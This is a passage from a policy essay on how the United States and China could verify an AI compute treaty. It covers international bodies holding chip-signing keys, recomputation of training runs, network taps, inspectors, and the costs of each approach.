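The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has more experience of sharing equipment with those it inspects. Its surveillance cameras sign each image inside a sealed housing. When it uses an instrument jointly with a state or regional authority, it needs its own seals and its own way to authenticate the data so that it can reach independent conclusions. If a plant operator owns the instrument, it is safest to copy the signal before it reaches the operator's computers. Sandia National Laboratories in the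 United States and European partners built a device that does this and signs the copy. The agency also commissions vulnerability tests of equipment before relying on it.

The equivalent of that device for chips would be a security processor, sealed by the international body, that reads the measurements before the chipmaker's firmware can change them. NVIDIA's GPUs have no such processor, so the retrofits described earlier would have to add one.

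The inspected state also needs protection from signing hardware that could leak its secrets. In the late 1970s Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia, was studying sensors that would report which American missile silos were in use. He realised that the proposed signatures had room for a few hidden bits, enough to help the Soviet Union tell which silo a message came from. Schnorr and ECDSA signatures have the same weakness, because a malicious signing chip could choose the nonce to carry hidden data. Some other schemes allow only one valid signature for each message, which leaves no room for hidden bits. If a treaty body supplied the signing hardware, the inspected state could reasonably insist on such a scheme.

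### What the body would need

The CTBTO and the IAEA both have their headquarters in Austria, which is neutral. But an organisation based in a neutral country can still be controlled by another state. Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, was secretly owned by the CIA and West German intelligence. Splitting the key between vaults in two or three countries, with guards from both powers at each one, would be safer because no single host could seize enough of the key to sign.

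An international body holding the root key would need legal immunity, because otherwise a court or security service could order it to sign, as a judge once ordered Apple to. The IAEA's members have agreed that its property and archives are inviolable, while ICANN has no such protection. General immunity law might be too weak. In 2019, the US Supreme Court held that a 1945 American statute gives international organisations only the same immunity as foreign governments, which does not cover all commercial activity. A body that charged fees for certificates would therefore be safer with its immunity written into the treaty.

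**Mixed staff.** International civil servants are supposed to take no instructions from their governments, but relying on that would be unwise. The body could require an American and a Chinese employee to act together on every sensitive step, so that if either were a spy, the other would be watching. Brazil and Argentina have used a form of this since the early 1990s, when they set up a joint agency that sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine nuclear sites and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones. Neither power should be free to reject the other's staff at will. In 2023, Iran barred about a third of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors assigned there.

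The United States owes 22% of the UN's regular budget under the current scale, and China owes about 20%. If the body holding the root key were funded the same way, either country could cripple it by paying late. A fee on each chip would be steadier. ICANN similarly gets most of its revenue from small charges for domain names. At 20 million chips a year, a $5 fee would raise $100 million, not far below the CTBTO's yearly budget of about $130 million. The fee would be less than 0.02% of the price of a $30,000 chip.

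Routine certificates should need no vote. If the witnesses' records match, the body signs, and a state that objects has to point to a mismatch. Revoking certificates or replacing the root would call for a vote in which the majority must include both powers. The IAEA's 35-member board can find a state in breach by majority vote, as it did with Iran in June 2025 by 19 votes to 3, with China voting against. Neither power would let a majority like that cancel the certificates of its entire fleet of chips. Requiring both powers' agreement would let an accused power block the revocation of its own false certificates, but the body could still publish its evidence, and the other power could stop accepting those chips without waiting for a vote.

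An international body would need a plan for states that withdraw from the treaty. States can leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice, and North Korea announced its departure in January 2003, after expelling inspectors. If a state left an AI treaty, the body could keep using a root key it held alone, but not one that required the departing state's share. The body would also need to know beforehand who would keep the vault if the departing state hosted it, and whether that state's chips would lose their certificates immediately. Immediate loss might punish foreign customers who had bought the chips in good faith.

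### What existing proposals would have the body do

Aarne and Petrie give an international body three main tasks. It would agree on a trusted chip design, starting with an interim standard based on existing technology. It would oversee production and keep a registry of chip factories, relevant chips and data centres. It would also decide which chips matter for AI. Manufacturing machines might need permission from the body's representative before producing a different design, which would let the body control what a factory makes.

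Besides certificates, their registry would record who owns each chip and ideally where it is, so that inspectors could visit at random to look for tampering. Owners would send failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction and would have to explain every period without power, which the chips would log. Aarne and Petrie think a registry would be unnecessary only if chips were perfectly tamper-proof, could always block violations, and faced no competition from unprotected chips. They consider these conditions very unlikely to be met when states first rely on the system.

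The proposed body's listed tasks do not include holding a signing key. Under the rule-setting scheme described earlier, each approving state would have a key and the body would have none. The proposal leaves open whether the body or each major state would supervise production. The body therefore fits the role of register-keeper better than that of root signer.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence, has drafted a treaty with a stronger agency. The agency would monitor the supply chain from memory and logic chips to server assembly, and members could sell AI chips only to other members. The rules for chipmaking equipment are stricter than those for chips, because a country might join, build up an industry and then leave. If monitoring proved impossible, the alternative would be a ban on new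 AI chips. These production rules rely on factory inspections and do not give anyone a signing key. If the treaty also relied on chips to report their own use, its agency would be the obvious candidate to certify them, but the drafters would have to add that power.

### Diplomacy in December 2026

The United States and China are far from creating any such arrangement. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. Xi told him the same day that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Chinese state media reports cited in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

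Trump's position is less fixed than that line suggests. After the summit, he said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). He seems to object mostly to global institutions and costly rules, so he might be more likely to accept a commission of two or three states than a UN agency.

Chinese and American officials also held their first AI dialogue in September, as part of their trade negotiations, and the governments then agreed to continue it and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. They could not agree on its name, and Washington calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" while Beijing calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which prints both texts. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing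 advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The next round was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, and another Trump–Xi meeting was expected at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

An incident channel doesn't need a root key, because each side chooses what to report. Public statements don't make clear who would staff it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The only commitment that might need checking is the leaders' reported agreement that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI. Bessent announced it in a television interview, but it was missing from the written statements after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control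 of military SI*. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the UN Security Council in September that governments should start with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build systems to verify each other's commitments. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) also describes the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. The organization could offer to keep a register, but the United States would be unlikely to accept a root signer that China had founded.

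### What chipmakers would have to give up

If an international body held the root key or a necessary share of it, a chipmaker could no longer certify chips alone for treaty purposes. NVIDIA could keep its present root for ordinary customers, but verifying states would not accept a chip that had only NVIDIA's certificate. NVIDIA also could not launch a new model under the treaty until the body had approved it. A register would restrict NVIDIA less, because NVIDIA would keep signing certificates itself and would only have to log each one before a verifier accepted it.

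All four roles would require device records. For each chip, the body would want the serial number, public key, model, factory, date of certification and first buyer. It would also want the number of wafers started and chips scrapped, since a list of certificates wouldn't show chips that were never certified. Storage would be easy, because 20 million records at a kilobyte each would take only 20 gigabytes. The obstacle is commercial. Like co-signing, the records would expose production to a competitor's government, and they would also show who was buying the chips. The body could publish hashes and keep the details for its inspectors, but every member could still see the total number of chips.

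Chipmakers would need to supply the same records for chips they had already sold, as far as they have them. They would also have to report returns and replacements promptly, and could not rely solely on their own servers to answer revocation queries.

### What governments would have to accept

Governments would have to pass laws, like the Chinese exemption suggested earlier, to protect the body from their own courts and security services. Ratification might be the hardest step for the United States, since a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The Senate rejected the nuclear test-ban treaty in 1999, and China has signed but not ratified it. Even so, the CTBTO has run its monitoring stations as a preparatory commission since the late 1990s. An AI body could begin the same way, with a register and no power to refuse anyone's chips.

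Both governments would have to admit foreign staff, as co-signing would also require. They would also have to pay for the body even when its findings embarrassed them, and share intelligence about undeclared sites if they wanted inspectors to act on it. Aarne and Petrie expect national agencies to search for violations and report them to the body. The same agencies would be trying to steal its key, and neither government could prove to the other that its own agencies had stopped.

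## Could a treaty work without a shared root?

A treaty could probably work without a shared root if the two states let monitoring equipment and inspectors into each other's data centres. The verifying state could then record the data going in and out of the chips, rerun a sample of the work on its own computers, and ignore the chips' signed reports. But nobody has built the whole system, it would reveal nothing about secret data centres, and someone would still have to vouch for the monitoring equipment.

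### Rerunning a sample of the work

Recomputation means repeating some of the work that a state has declared, to see whether the results match. For a training run, it could go like this:

1. As the model trains, the inspected state saves a copy of it every hour, along with the data and code it used in that hour.
2. It sends the verifying state a hash of each saved copy and its data. The hashes don't reveal the contents, but the state can no longer change its records unnoticed.
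3. After the run, the verifying state chooses some of the hours at random.
4. The inspected state loads its records for those hours onto a small computer cluster that both sides guard, and the cluster checks them against the hashes.
5. The cluster starts from one saved copy, repeats the hour of training, and compares the result with the next saved copy.

DeepSeek's 56-day run would contain 1,344 such hours. If a state had invented a tenth of them, a random sample of 30 would include at least one invented hour about 96% of the time. Rerunning those 30 hours would take 256 chips about ten days, assuming the smaller cluster was as efficient per chip as the original. Baker and colleagues warn that a state might be able to fake records that pass a rerun, so inspectors would need further tests to detect such fakes.

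If the reruns match, the verifying state has good evidence that the declared data and code produced the declared model, no matter who certified the chips. But a match doesn't show which chips did the training, or what other chips were doing. A state could pass every rerun of an honest training run while training a second model elsewhere.

The two sides also have to trust the cluster. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifying state supply and operate the machines, while the inspected state controls everything that leaves the room. This is harder if the original work ran on a rival's chips. China might need NVIDIA chips to repeat an American run, because fully emulating an AI chip on other hardware takes about 10,000 times as much computing, according to one expert Baker and colleagues interviewed.

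*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya from MIRI, suggests a way to use a chip without trusting it. A small computer made by the verifying state sends the chip the inputs but not the result that the inspected state claimed, then compares the chip's output with that result. A rigged chip can't fake a match because it doesn't have the claimed result.

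Matching results exactly is hard because AI chips round numbers as they add them, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions. According to Cankaya, rerunning a model's answers to requests exactly requires knowing five things: the type of chip, the model's weights, how the chips divided the work, the software versions, and how many requests the chips processed together. Only the last changes from moment to moment, and the operator can log it. Cankaya has demonstrated such a rerun on a model with about four billion parameters, which is very small by current standards.

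### Monitoring the cables

Recomputation checks only the work that a state declares, so Cankaya's system also records the traffic on the cables. Inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of perhaps a few hundred chips and make sure data could enter or leave each group only through monitored links. They would install a network tap on each link, which copies passing traffic.

The tap hashes the packets of each customer request to the chips and each answer, without interpreting them. It sends the hashes out over an optical fibre, and a passive splitter gives both states the same signal. The inspected state keeps the original traffic and recomputes the hashes to confirm that the tap is sending nothing else.

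Later, the verifying state picks some hashes at random. The inspected state must feed the matching traffic into a sealed room in its own data centre. The room contains three small computer clusters, one from each state and one from a third party. Each cluster checks the traffic against the hashes, reruns the work, and tests whether the work complied with the treaty. The result leaves the room only if all three clusters agree.

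By Cankaya's figures, a sample of 3,000 checks that find no violations gives 95% confidence that no more than 0.1% of a data centre's work broke the rules, whether the site handled a million requests or a billion. This assumes that each check reliably recognises a violation.

Better cryptography might eventually replace the sealed room. A zero-knowledge proof would let the inspected state show that it did a computation correctly without revealing the data. Proving one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model currently takes a single GPU about 13 minutes. Cankaya calculates that 100 GPUs in a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 such proofs a day. If all of them passed, the verifying state could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules. The largest models would take far more computation to prove, and nobody has yet worked out how to reproduce the chips' rounding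 inside such a proof.

### Who certifies the monitors?

In Cankaya's design, the only parts that both states have to inspect and accept are simple ones without computing logic, such as fibre splitters and one-way optical links. The design avoids requiring either state to trust the other's electronics because nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronic systems that both sides could trust, and failed with anything beyond the simplest chips.

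If the taps sign their hashes, the verifying state can certify the keys of the taps it supplied, because no other state has to rely on them. In effect, each state runs a private root for its own monitors. This differs from the national roots described earlier, where each state vouches for its own compliance.

But the inspected state physically controls the building and might replace a tap with a copy that sends false hashes. Cankaya proposes continuous monitoring of the site, plus random inspections that check who made each device. Inspectors would need a reliable way to recognise their own taps, and they would have to supervise manufacture and delivery much as they would for AI chips. Supervising taps would probably be easier, because a tap is far simpler than a GPU and doesn't need the most advanced factories.

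The third party's cluster is a weaker point. Cankaya wants the three clusters to have different hardware, software and supply chains so that one flaw can't corrupt them all. Few countries could build a computer without American or Chinese parts, so a third state's machine might not be very independent. Cankaya also wants each state to distrust any chip made abroad, a rule most countries could not follow.

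Disagreements between the clusters would cause trouble too. A malicious cluster could leak one bit of secret data by deliberately failing, so the states would have to agree on how many failures to tolerate. A cheater caught by a mismatch could also blame a software bug. Cankaya proposes testing the system first to learn how often it gives false alarms, but leaves the rules for an investigation to the negotiators. That seems a serious gap, because a state could hide real violations among false alarms if they were common.

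Several engineering questions are also open, including how to install and power the taps securely. A cheat could try to send data past the taps by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks defences could keep such leaks below a few kilobits per second, but nobody has tested these defences on a working prototype of the system.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. They think that a full version of each could detect violations on its own, and that using several would make up for weaknesses in any one.

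| Layer | Source of evidence | Relies on the AI chip's own security? | Readiness, in their assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features built into AI chips | Signed records of the chip's work | Yes | Severe security problems, and states may have to replace existing chips |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | No | Could fit existing chips, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
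| Analogue sensors | Power use and other measurements, with recomputation | No | Unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | No | Ready to use, effectiveness unclear |
| Interviews | Answers from staff | No | Fairly simple and well precedented, effectiveness unclear |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking | No | Well precedented, effectiveness unclear |

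Only the first layer needs a root signer for AI chips. The taps and sensors need secure electronics, but the verifying state can choose who makes them. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade all three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The layers that rely on people could start much sooner.

Training a leading model involves many people who might reveal the project. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini listed 1,254. But OpenAI listed only 85 of the GPT-4 contributors as "core", and a government could limit a secret project to a small, carefully vetted team. AI systems that write code may also reduce the number of people it needs.

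Off-chip evidence is meant to catch violations involving thousands of chips over several months. The 1,000 hidden chips in the earlier example could escape notice because measurements of power or network traffic have margins of error. Such evidence is therefore a poor fit for a treaty with very low limits, unless inspectors also count the chips.

### How soon states could use it

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues in a large group led from Oxford, examines what states could verify under difficult conditions. It assumes that companies can train models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms quickly make a given number of chips more capable. It also assumes that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover even that work.

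Under these assumptions, the paper concludes that states can't yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. Rules on AI-enabled weapons would remain hard to verify. States could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a shared project.

They describe two ways to get there. One uses security features already present in some AI chips, so it depends on the chipmaker's root. The other uses taps like Cankaya's. Both would record hashes of the work. The states would build and guard a neutral data centre together, and it would check a state's data against those hashes. The two methods could run side by side, "backed by different roots of trust", so a state that corrupted the chipmaker would still have to defeat the taps.

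Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about existing chips than Baker and colleagues, but both may be right for different uses. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, in a summary of Harack and colleagues' work, says that current chips can already support small-scale verification of less sensitive computations, and that a system for large-scale use "may take a few years of intense effort". Verification is much harder when a military rival has access to the chipmaker, and the doubts of Baker and colleagues carry more weight in that case.

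Harack and colleagues think states could develop and install new devices outside the chip in as little as several months, whereas new features inside chips would take years to spread. Several months looks optimistic for a whole country, because Baker and colleagues note that precise monitoring might require one device for each data-centre AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions.

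Sending inspectors is probably the fastest option. The 2025 MIRI report *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often substitute for technical methods that aren't ready. An inspector can count chips, check the cabling and watch a computation being rerun without relying on a certificate. But an inspector can't tell which model a GPU is running, so visits work better for limits on the number of chips than for rules on what the chips compute.

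### Recognising a GPU by its timing

Inspectors might also identify a GPU without a key from its maker. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, June 2026) proposes measuring how long each of a GPU's processing units takes to reach different parts of its memory. The delays form a pattern that depends on the chip's physical layout. An ordinary customer renting the GPU can run the test.

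Alpay and Alpay tried it on five rented NVIDIA GPUs. On one, the pattern barely changed during six hours of heavy work. A simple classifier also told two GPUs apart every time, but these were different products with different numbers of processing units. A treaty would require telling apart thousands of chips of the same model, and for that Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research.

The method has other limits. Someone has to record each chip's pattern in advance. The test doesn't check firmware, and the chip's owner can refuse to run it. Alpay and Alpay consider the chipmaker's own attestation stronger where a chip supports it. A government could probably also measure its chips and send back saved results, because a timing pattern isn't secret the way a private key is. The test would be more useful to inspectors standing beside the machine with their own equipment.

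Cankaya describes another timing test, which checks for spare memory. The verifying state fills a server's memory with random data and demands pieces of it at short notice. If the operator has moved some of the data to another server to make room for a secret program, the answer takes one or two microseconds instead of about 0.1. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that timing can distinguish one server's memory from another's over a data-centre network.

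### What the alternatives cost

| | Chip certificates | Taps and recomputation | Inspectors, informants and intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Intrusion** | Light at the data centre, heavy at the factory | Rival equipment inside the data centre | Rival staff on site, and contact with employees |
| **Staff** | Mostly at factories | Guards, installers and technicians at every site | Many inspectors, or a large intelligence service |
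| **Undeclared sites** | No direct evidence | No evidence | The best chance of finding them |
| **Secrets at risk** | Production figures | Model weights and customer data, if the sealed room leaks | Whatever staff see or reveal |
| **Time** | Now with the maker's root, years for supervised chips | Months for a pilot, probably years at scale | Soonest |

Certificates are the cheapest to check. Cankaya wants monitoring equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For 100,000 chips at $30,000 each, those limits are $300 million and $30 million. Guards would add to the cost. If two states each kept two guards at a site around the clock, they would need about 17 people on 40-hour weeks, before holidays and sick leave, or about 840 people for fifty sites.

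The strongest objection to recomputation is that it endangers secrets. A signed verdict is a small file, but a rerun puts a company's most valuable model in the same room as a rival's computer. Cankaya's plan keeps the data inside the owner's building, but this leaves many rooms to guard. The neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose would be easier to guard because there might be only one, but the data would have to travel to it.

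Neither certificates nor taps can reveal an undeclared data centre. Baker and colleagues would track random samples of chips from the factory until their destruction, and use informants and spies to find the rest. Certificates do help a little, since inspectors can use a reliable list of chips to work out how many they should be able to find.

### How strong the root would have to be

If signed verdicts were the only evidence, the root and everything beneath it would have to withstand attacks by a government. With other evidence, the root can be weaker, though how much weaker depends on what else the verifying state can see.

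Inspectors installing taps would expose the earlier fraud with 1,000 software keys, because they have to connect a tap to every group of chips and would notice that chips were missing. The state would do better to leave the chips off its declaration, since only factory records, informants or intelligence could then expose it. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheat will choose to cheat wherever it is least likely to be caught, so strengthening the root further would add little once hidden sites were the easier way to cheat.

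The root's main job under such a treaty would be to keep an accurate count of chips. It would have to prevent a state from adding or removing more chips than the treaty could tolerate without leaving a record that inspectors could check. The treaty could tolerate a few hundred false certificates if its limit on clusters were 100,000 chips, but not if the limit were 1,000.

The root would have to be much stronger if the states refused taps or reruns at some sites, as they might at military ones. At those sites, the chips' own reports could be the only evidence of what they computed.

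Combining sources also helps only if they fail separately. If chip verdicts and taps each missed half of all violations, and their failures were unrelated, together they would miss a quarter. If the chipmaker also supplied the taps, one order from its government could defeat both, so the verifying state should choose a different supplier for the taps. If a rerun contradicts a signed verdict of compliance, the treaty should let the rerun trigger an inspection, because the verifying state controlled more of the equipment used for the rerun.
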